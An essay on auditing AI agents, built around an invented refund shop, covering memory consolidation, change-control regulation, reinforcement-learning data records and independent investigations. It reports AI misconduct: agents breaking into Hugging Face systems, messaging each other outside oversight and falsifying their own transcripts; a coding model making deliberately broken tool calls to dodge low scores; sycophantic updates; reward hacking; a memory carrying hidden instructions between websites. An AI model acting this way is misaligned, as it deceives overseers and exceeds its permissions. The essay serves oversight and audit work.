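None of this works well if the agent changes between updates, as an agent with persistent memory does. Its weights stay the same, but what it learned on Monday can affect a refund on Friday. The shop then has a slightly different version of its agent for each customer, though it may think it has only one.

The agent usually saves only parts of a conversation. A model extracts what seems useful and merges it with older entries, a process called consolidation. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether consolidation preserves the limits on how an agent may use a statement. A customer who says "I live in Seattle" gives the agent a reason to update the customer's profile, while a third party's report of the same fact does not. But both may end up in memory as "The user lives in Seattle", and the agent can no longer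 tell them apart.

The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations based on airline, retail and telecom tasks. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or instruction directly. In the other, the same content came only from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as a tool's output or a suggestion by the assistant. They then combined seven ways of writing memories with seven recent models, and used another model to judge the results.

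In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory gained authority that its source didn't have. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the unauthorised statements, ranging from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another 74.0% never entered memory, and only 8.2% were saved with their limits intact. The one combination without failures had saved none of the unauthorised statements. A low failure rate therefore often means that the statements weren't saved, rather than that they were saved accurately. When the researchers instructed the models to keep the statement, the failure rate for the simplest memory prompt rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. A further instruction to preserve the source reduced it to 9.9%.

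The researchers next gave agents the saved statements and a task that depended on them. Without being told the source, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the equivalent permitted action in 49.4%, so they treated the two kinds of memory alike. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate, correct label stating what the memory could authorise reduced them to 5.8%, while permitted actions rose slightly to 53.9%. One small model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases, while the other six did so in no more than 1.7%.

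Shah and Kathrotia's claim that storing such a label eliminated the unauthorised actions is true of one test, in which a model identified each memory's source and ordinary software assigned the label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the number of permitted tasks completed barely changed (139 before, 140 after). But the test used only one pair of models, and zero in 350 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. The rate could be higher still, since all 350 cases came from 50 original conversations.

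A shop couldn't copy the labels from Zhan and colleagues' scheme unchanged. The scheme counts a user's own words as authorised but not a tool's output, and the invented shop would want almost the reverse for money. A customer can authorise a new delivery address, but a customer's claim that "my refund limit is $5,000" should authorise nothing, and the agent has to trust the payment ledger, which is a tool. The researchers say that each company must set its own policy for labels.

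Old memories can also be wrong because the facts have changed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. In a second study they cite, an agent carried hidden instructions in its memory from one product page to other websites, similar to their hypothetical case of the long web page.

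Shah and Kathrotia propose that whenever the harness merges memories, it should record the source entries, the authority label and any entries that the new one replaces. An auditor of the invented shop could then ask which memories affected refunds, who or what supplied them and whether they were still valid. Samples should include decisions about customers with long histories, because a test with an empty memory would miss failures caused by stored memories.

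### Changes approved in advance

Reviewing every change separately is slow, and some regulators will approve a series of planned changes at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

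The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a final version from December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers. The guidance also describes which changes still need one.

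The invented shop could use the same idea internally. Its plan might let engineers reword the summary prompt whenever the new version passes all the fixed cases and keeps every spending limit in a set of new cases. The plan would not cover raising the refund limit or adding a store-credit tool. It works for changes the shop can describe and test in advance. A supplier's next model is a poor candidate, since the shop doesn't know how it will differ.

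The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after a "substantial modification." In the text adopted in 2024, this means a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

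The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but providers of many high-risk systems in the EU carry out the assessment themselves. A provider may therefore be the only one to have examined its list of permitted changes before release.

The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a refund agent unfairly refuses a customer and saves "previous claim rejected" to its memory, it may treat that note as a reason to refuse the next claim. The invented shop's agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory would count.

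### What US bank regulators expect

Banks have long had to manage mathematical models that change, and the main US guidance on doing so was a 2011 letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank can't rely on it as a standard for a language-model agent. It also isn't enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

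Its principles still fit agents fairly well. Validation generally happens before a model's first use, and the timing of later validations depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough influence to have a model changed.

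The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said it would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In November it published a separate framework for its examiners. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that this framework covers generative and agentic AI but creates no new requirements. It also suggests that banks consider how they would suspend an AI system or reverse its harmful actions. The OCC calls the framework a "living document", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so the text may change often.

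### Frozen versions or continuous updates?

A frozen agent is much easier to audit. Every decision sampled since its release adds to the evidence about the same version, and an auditor can rerun an old case on the system that produced it. Frequent updates split that evidence across versions. If the invented shop's staff can check 2,000 decisions a month, they can check 2,000 per version with monthly releases but only about 500 with weekly ones. At 500 decisions per version, violation rates of 1.0% and 1.8% would give a z-score of only 1.1.

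But freezing an agent preserves its faults. The version that dropped the daily limit at noon would have kept dropping it. The agent's surroundings also change, as customers learn which stories earn a refund and the shop revises its policy. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks to monitor models because a model can deteriorate when products, clients or markets change. When the supplier eventually withdraws the old model, the shop has to make one large change instead of several small ones.

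Continuous updating allows quick repairs, which is valuable when attackers have found a weakness. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, has acknowledged that banks may need room to "pilot, test, and iteratively improve" new technology that they have not yet fully integrated into critical systems. This supports experiments, but it gives little support for letting an agent rewrite itself while it handles customers' money.

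Scheduled releases seem the better default for an agent that makes payments. The shop could freeze the weights, prompts and tools for a month or a quarter, and release urgent repairs sooner under a waiver that expires unless the shop then runs the full tests. Retrieved documents and memory have to change more often, because a frozen copy of the returns policy would soon be wrong. These changes are safer if no document or memory can raise a spending limit. That limit belongs in the policy engine, where it changes only when a named person approves a new rule.

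## How is reinforcement-learning data governed?

A policy engine enforces its limits regardless of what the model has learned, but it covers only part of an agent's conduct, and training can change the rest. The invented shop uses reinforcement learning to retrain its agent on past and simulated conversations. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering from crashes during such training, describes a three-step cycle. The model produces a batch of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), a grader gives each one a score (the reward), and the software uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights. The adjusted model then produces the next batch.

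The model learns what counts as a good refund decision only through these scores. If the scores conflict with the written policy, training follows the scores. The shop therefore has to control which tasks, rollouts and graders it uses, and keep a record that lets somebody find out later what the model learned from them.

### One update on the invented shop's agent

Suppose the shop gives its agent the same simulated complaint eight times. The customer has already received $800 that day and wants another $400. The training copy of the shop has no policy engine, so nothing blocks the payment. The agent pays in two attempts, and a grader that measures only customer satisfaction gives each a reward of 1. The agent correctly refuses in the other six, which annoys the customer, so each gets a reward of 0.

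A common training method compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The mean reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The normalised advantage is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- improper refund: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- refusal: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This update would therefore favour the improper refunds over the correct refusals, which nobody at the shop wanted.

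A rule check that sets the reward to 0 whenever an attempt breaks the daily limit would stop training from encouraging improper refunds, but the agent would still pay them about a quarter of the time. All eight rewards would be 0, so no attempt would be better than average and the group would provide no training signal. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training recipe, DAPO, that removes groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

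A penalty has a different effect:

| Reward for each improper refund | Advantage of improper refunds | Advantage of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

The penalty discourages the improper refunds, but it encourages all six refusals equally, including any that blamed the bank. A grader that can tell the refusals apart would be better. If three of the refusals earned 1 for giving the real reason and the other five attempts earned 0, those three would have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77.

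### What to record for each training item

An auditor can repeat this calculation only if the shop kept the whole group, since the advantage of one attempt depends on the other seven. Each item needs roughly these fields:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task and environment version | Complaint 14, with $800 already paid in the ledger |
| Model version | The April release |
| Rollout | Every message, tool call and result, including failed calls |
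| Grader version and what it saw | Satisfaction grader 3, which saw only the conversation |
| Reward | 1, for an advantage of +1.73 |
| Data source | A simulated customer |
| Permission to use it | None needed for a simulation; otherwise a consent or contract clause, with its date |
| Reason for inclusion or removal | Passed the filter for complete conversations |

Li and colleagues propose ten similar fields for agent data, including the starting state, failed actions, the condition for success and the version of whatever checks it. They want each sample to have its own lineage, because a description of the whole dataset can't explain an individual item. They also warn against keeping only tidy, successful runs, since failures and retries help show which actions mattered. None of the ten fields covers permission, probably because their aim is to explain why a model improved.

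The record should include the environment because a $400 refund can be right or wrong depending on what the ledger showed. *Belayer* makes a similar point about agents that change files as they work, and treats a rollout as consistent only if the saved log matches the saved files and running programs.

Models are trained on tokens, and even a complete transcript may not preserve them exactly, because converting text back into tokens can give a different sequence from the one the model produced. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, therefore treats the original tokens as the authoritative record and keeps the transcript for inspection. An auditor will read the transcript, but the company should be able to match it to the original tokens.

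Some software already supports this kind of record. *AgentWorld* (2026) has a dashboard where staff can trace each run's reward, source and model version, and remove stale or poor data before training. Staff should record why they removed each item, because a removal rule can change what the model learns.

The training setup in *VeriGraph* (2026), for instance, ignores runs in which the agent didn't submit an answer in time or none of its tool calls worked. This stops the model from imitating its own malformed attempts early in training. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a problem with a similar rule in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used to discard examples with invalid tool calls. Its model, Composer, learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a bad score. In the refund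 example, this would be like replacing an advantage of −0.58 with no score. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

### Tracing a habit back to its reward

Suppose an auditor finds that the invented shop's agent has begun to exceed the daily limit when customers mention an illness. The auditor first runs the same cases on each saved version to find where the behavior began. The auditor then searches that version's training rollouts for the behavior and compares the advantages of the rollouts that show it with those of other attempts at the same tasks. If the rollouts that show it have high advantages, the grader is the most likely cause, and rescoring them with the previous grader would show whether a recent change to the grader was responsible. If their advantages are close to zero, the behavior probably came from somewhere else, such as an edited prompt.

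These comparisons show only a correlation. A stronger test is to retrain from the previous version with the suspect rewards corrected and see whether the habit still appears. Results vary by chance between training runs, so one run may not be enough, and for a large model even one may be too expensive.

OpenAI has carried out a search of this kind for a mostly harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* explains that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for these metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Deep Feed (2026), a news site that summarised the post, this personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. If those figures are right, it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did.

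The habit also spread beyond that personality through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. An auditor who checked only the latest model's rewards could miss the cause, because the habit might have come from examples that an older model wrote. The source field should therefore name the model that produced each example.

### When users supply the reward

Habits that a model learns in training can do more damage when the reward comes from what users like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting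 sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The checks before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward. Users who rate flattery highly during training will probably do the same in a trial. Tests held out of training therefore need new cases and a separate source of scores. The payment ledger could provide those scores for the invented shop's agent.

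The case is good evidence that a company can miss such a fault, but weaker evidence that user ratings caused it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". Its account doesn't mention a version trained without the ratings, which would have been the best test.

Cursor relies much more heavily on live use. Jackson and colleagues say that it can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Cursor reports that in live comparisons, its measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and its measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.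 It gives no margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, so Cursor changed the reward. Reviewers reading one conversation at a time might have missed this, since a clarifying question is often reasonable.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader or environment, is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback. A person trying to finish some work will notice bad code, whereas a simulated test only records a higher score. This is plausible for programmers, who suffer from their own agent's mistakes, but much less so for customers seeking refunds, who gain at the shop's expense when the agent overpays them.

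A customer who wants larger refunds might even manipulate the ratings by opening several accounts and praising every generous decision the agent makes. Normalisation can make this worse, because it gives rare rewards more weight. If only one of the eight attempts had earned a 1, its advantage would have been +2.65 instead of +1.73.

The invented shop could limit how much any one customer's ratings affect an update, and ignore praise for decisions that broke a rule. It could also link each rating to its account, so that staff who discover a fraudulent rating can find others from the same account. A patient group with many accounts might still get past these safeguards, so I would not let ratings alone decide the reward for anything that moves money.

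### Faulty tasks and graders

Training can also reward the wrong behavior when no user is involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated its training and said in a technical report that August that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment instead of doing the task as intended. The agents were especially likely to probe their environment when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

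OpenAI reviewed millions of rollouts from past training and tests, including the models' chains of thought. Out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

The rise is what one would expect if the rewards were teaching this behaviour, and OpenAI found individual cases in which the agent was rewarded for it. But OpenAI was examining its own training and knew what it was looking for, and other changes during the training run could also explain the rise. OpenAI also says the boundary is hard to draw because users often want an agent to find a shortcut.

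A broken task can also teach a small company's agent to use tools it shouldn't. Suppose an order is missing from the invented shop's training copy, so the agent can't confirm the purchase by the permitted route. If it can score only by using a tool meant for managers, training will reward it for doing so. Somebody should have checked that the task could be completed by the permitted route before adding it to the training data.

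In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how to find such faults. They trained groups of agents in 147 environments and audited the rollouts every one to three days, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. Their software checked for crashes, sessions that ended more than once, signs that an agent had seen the answer, and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the finished work to see what it really did.

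They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The main faults included these, and one repository could have several:

| Fault | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The environment revealed the answer or part of it | 60 |
| Software failures ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader gave wrong scores, or the task was broken | 34 |
| The system blocked honest work or hid its results | 23 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
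| A language-model grader failed, for example by giving no verdict | 11 |

The environments were audited before training, but many types of fault first became visible in the rollouts. Fixing one fault could move the problem elsewhere. After one repair, 24 of 66 sessions reached the solution by a different route, and these scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

A grader may also record a system failure as the agent's failure. Suppose the invented shop's ledger lookup often times out, and the grader gives those attempts 0. An agent that checks the ledger before paying would then score worse than one that doesn't, so the agent would learn in training to skip the check.

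Zarov and colleagues' simplest grader audit is to check that trivial strategies score about zero. The invented shop could try one agent that refunds everybody and another that refuses everybody. The satisfaction grader would give nearly full marks to the agent that refunds everybody, so the shop would discover the problem before training. It should also test the grader on decisions that people have already labelled. Li and colleagues note that fixed rules can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, while language-model graders can respond to superficial cues.

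A bad grader may cause harm beyond a single task. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned reward hacks in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

Some companies now have rules for intervening during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring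 adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The invented shop doesn't need controls on that scale, but it could decide in advance to stop training if, say, more than 2% of rollouts break the daily limit.

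### Permission, privacy and deletion

The most realistic training data often comes from real customers, who may not have agreed to its use. A customer who told the invented shop about her hospital stay did so to get a refund. Under the GDPR, the shop needs a legal basis for training on her message as well as for handling her claim, and health information has extra protection. Removing her name may not make the message anonymous, because the dates and her order could still identify her. Simulated customers avoid much of this problem, but Jackson and colleagues use live data because people are hard to simulate.

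Contracts can be stricter than the law. If the shop ran its agent for other retailers, one retailer might forbid all training on its conversations, while another might allow it only for a model that nobody else uses. The underlying model's supplier may also restrict using its outputs to train other models. The shop therefore needs to record permission for each item and check it before each training run, because an item collected under old terms may not be usable under new ones.

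A customer usually can't see whether a supplier keeps such a promise. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require access to the weights or the training data. An auditor uploads documents containing a trigger, asks questions about them, and gives feedback that rewards a particular harmless behaviour when the trigger is present. If a later version of the model shows that behaviour more often with the trigger than without it, the supplier has probably trained on the documents' content.

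The test can show only whether the supplier's training uses retrieved documents at all, not whether it included a particular contract or complaint. A negative result is weak evidence that the documents weren't used, because the planted signal may have been too weak to detect. The test would work in much the same way as manipulated ratings, with an outsider using feedback to change the model.

Removing data from a trained model is harder than keeping it out of training. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. The shop can delete a conversation from its storage, but the updates based on it remain in the model's weights, mixed with the effects of other training data.

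Reinforcement learning complicates deleting data, because each update affects the rollouts that follow. Suppose a customer's conversation was used in the third of ten updates. The models that produced the rollouts for the last seven updates had all learned from it. Deleting the conversation and repeating only the third update would leave those seven updates based on rollouts from the old models.

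Removing one rollout can also change the advantages of the others. If the shop deleted one of the two rewarded refunds from the group of eight and recalculated, the advantage of the remaining improper refund would rise from +1.73 to +2.45. An auditor should therefore check how a deletion affects the rest of the group.

The most reliable solution is to return to a version of the model from before the data was used and retrain without it. OpenAI may do something similar for a different reason. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model was less honest about its actions, and hopes to run further reinforcement learning from the same base model. Retraining can be very expensive, and it works only if the company kept the earlier version and knows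 which items to leave out.

Researchers have proposed methods called machine unlearning, which take less computation and try to remove an item's influence directly. Their success is hard to verify, since a model may stop repeating a customer's story but still make slightly different refund decisions because of it. For the invented shop, waiting a month or two before training on any conversation would be more practical, so that most objections and deletion requests arrive first. The shop could also remove personal details during that time.

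### Should an audit finding become a reward?

Once a company can check its agent automatically, it may want to train the agent to pass the check. Training can correct the source of a fault that an audit would find only after somebody had been affected. *TRACER* (2026) takes this approach with an agent that answers questions about images. The agent has to attach a record of its sources to each sentence, and the reward is zero if the answer is wrong or the record fails verification. OpenAI is also extending its use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning.

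A model trained to pass a check may learn to do so without doing what the company wanted. In one of Mishra and colleagues' training runs, for example, the model learned to trigger a judge's false alarms. *TRACER* also measures the share of an agent's tool calls that its answer cites. An agent could raise that share by citing results it didn't need, which would make the record look more thorough without making it more informative.

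How serious this is depends on how closely the check matches the rule. Checking the ledger total is almost the same as checking the $1,000 daily limit itself, so an agent that learns to pass has mostly learned to follow the rule, provided it doesn't shift the money to store credit. An LLM judge's rating of honesty is a much looser measure, and an agent trained on it could learn which phrases the judge rates as sincere. I would use checks like the ledger total as rewards and keep most checks like the LLM judge for audits.

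The dispute is sharpest over the chain of thought. OpenAI had earlier found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning was very good at detecting attempts to subvert coding tests. During training, the agent found two reward hacks that affected nearly all of the environments. If the reward penalised the model for writing down such plans, the model might learn to hide them without abandoning them. The company would then lose one of its best ways to detect the problem. According to TNW (2026), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere described this kind of monitoring in July 2025 as a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

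OpenAI, however, reports that reinforcement learning at its current scale doesn't appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. This finding is about reinforcement learning in general, and directly rewarding or penalizing the reasoning text could have a different effect.

Keeping the chain of thought away from graders is also difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Anthropic reported this in an assessment of its Mythos model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer's statement that its graders don't see the reasoning therefore needs evidence. If the company stores exactly what each grader received, an auditor can search those inputs for reasoning text.

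Even a check that is never used to compute the reward can lose its independence if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the invented shop trains 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and tests each on 500 held-out decisions. There is a 56% chance that the version with the fewest violations shows at most one, an apparent rate of 0.2% or less. The shop would then release that version believing that training had cut violations by at least four-fifths, although all 20 versions were equally good. It needs a fresh set of decisions to estimate the chosen version's real rate.

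A model can also pass a new test for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The paper proposes testing for reward-seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs. The invented shop could use a simpler version of the coin test, with cases in which the customer doesn't mention an earlier refund and only the ledger shows the $800. These cases should reveal whether its agent has learned to obey the daily limit only when the customer mentions the refund.

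## Who carries out the audit, with what access and under what rules?

The people who know an agent best are often the ones whose work is in question. In the invented refund case, the engineer who wrote the summary prompt could probably explain the third $400 refund faster than anyone else. That engineer also has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the model. The invented shop could ask any of four groups to examine the refunds:

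| Who examines them | What they can see | What compromises their independence |
|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the agent | The code, prompts, live systems and logs | They are judging their own work |
| A separate risk or compliance function | Policies, approvals and whatever logs the team shares | They may have approved the agent or written the faulty rule |
| Internal audit | Potentially any record in the company | They work for the same employer |
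| An outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The company usually pays them and decides whether to hire them again |

The team that runs the agent should usually investigate first, because it can stop further losses. But it can also overlook serious failures. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

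A risk function works less directly with the code, so it relies more on what the engineers tell it. If the invented shop's compliance department had approved the agent's release without asking whether the $1,000 daily limit was in the policy engine, reviewing the refunds would also mean reviewing that approval.

Internal auditors have more protection. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, the head of internal audit answers to the board, and auditors don't review activities they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An engineer who moved from the shop's agent team to internal audit in March couldn't review that agent until the following March. Small companies often have no internal audit department, and many that do may have nobody in it who can read a trace.

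An outside auditor has no career at the company to protect, but knows less about its systems than an insider and sees only what the company provides. Even an auditor who takes no fee can depend on the company to choose the evidence or to approve the report before publication.

### What credentials and certificates test

In 2025, ISACA introduced a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised auditing qualification, such as ISACA's certificate for information-systems auditors. The multiple-choice exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques.

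An exam like this can show that a candidate knows a refund log needs customer identifiers. It is a weaker test of whether the candidate would notice that they were missing from a real log of 10,000 entries, or could work out which of two causes led to the third refund. A company hiring an auditor could give candidates an old trace with a known fault and ask them to find it.

Other standards apply to organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct faults. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

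The invented shop could have held a valid certificate on the Tuesday of the three refunds. The certifier would have asked whether the shop had assessed the risk of improper refunds, made someone responsible for it and followed its own procedures. The certifier would probably have looked at some records as evidence, but the certificate wouldn't mean that the refunds in those records complied with policy.

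The standard includes a control on event logs, which lets the organisation decide when to keep them as long as it does so at least while the system is in use. The standard doesn't specify which fields a refund log needs. The organisation also defines what its management system covers, so a customer who sees the certificate should check that it covers the refund agent and not just, say, the product recommendations.

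ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including their competence in AI. It builds on a general standard under which a certifier that has advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying that system. The company still chooses and pays its certifier. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year. An agent with monthly releases would go through 36 versions over those three years.

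A SOC 2 Type 2 report, which accountants already produce for many software suppliers, can come closer to covering individual decisions. The accountant tests whether particular controls worked over a period, often by sampling records. If the daily refund limit were one of those controls, the accountant could check a sample of customers' daily refund totals. But the company chooses most of the controls the report covers, and it might not include that one.

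### Three investigators and seven questions

The best-documented outside examination of agents' conduct so far probably followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

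On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were any of them not meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

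OpenAI asked for the last question. The test, ExploitGym, gives agents computer security problems, and its makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

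The agreement left out some of the questions that matter most to a company deciding whether to trust these models. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also didn't assess OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards or its planned repairs.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI wiped the earlier message board on 6 July. For the days before that, the investigators saw one transcript and had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. Financial auditors also accept written assurances from managers, but treat them as weaker than evidence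 they have checked themselves.

### How the evidence arrived

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' messages. During the visit it added about 200 transcripts and the full collection of messages, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators submitted a draft with a warning that they could not draw confident conclusions.

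On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set, because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete the existing set was by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they could trace only three, and OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then ran a larger test and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

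OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and included every ExploitGym run from the main week that mentioned the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts and brought the total, without duplicates, to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of another six.

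METR concludes that the agents in this set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 successes in 100 begins at about 94.6%. Some transcripts lacked parts of a run, so METR estimates that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity, which is still a large improvement on 30%.

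The test would work for almost any audit in which the company supplies the evidence. For the invented shop, the auditor could draw the random sample from the payment provider's records.

The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### Altered records and an unreliable analyst

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, meaning the transcript didn't show what the agent had really run or what result it received. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed some cases they knew about, and METR can't rule out subtler falsification.

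A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it, so it would not have solved this. The investigators could compare the transcripts with the messages, which came from a different system. But agents had gained administrator access to that system by the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. The investigators saw no successful deletions and think major changes are unlikely.

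The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. A timestamp on every tool call would have made these estimates unnecessary.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

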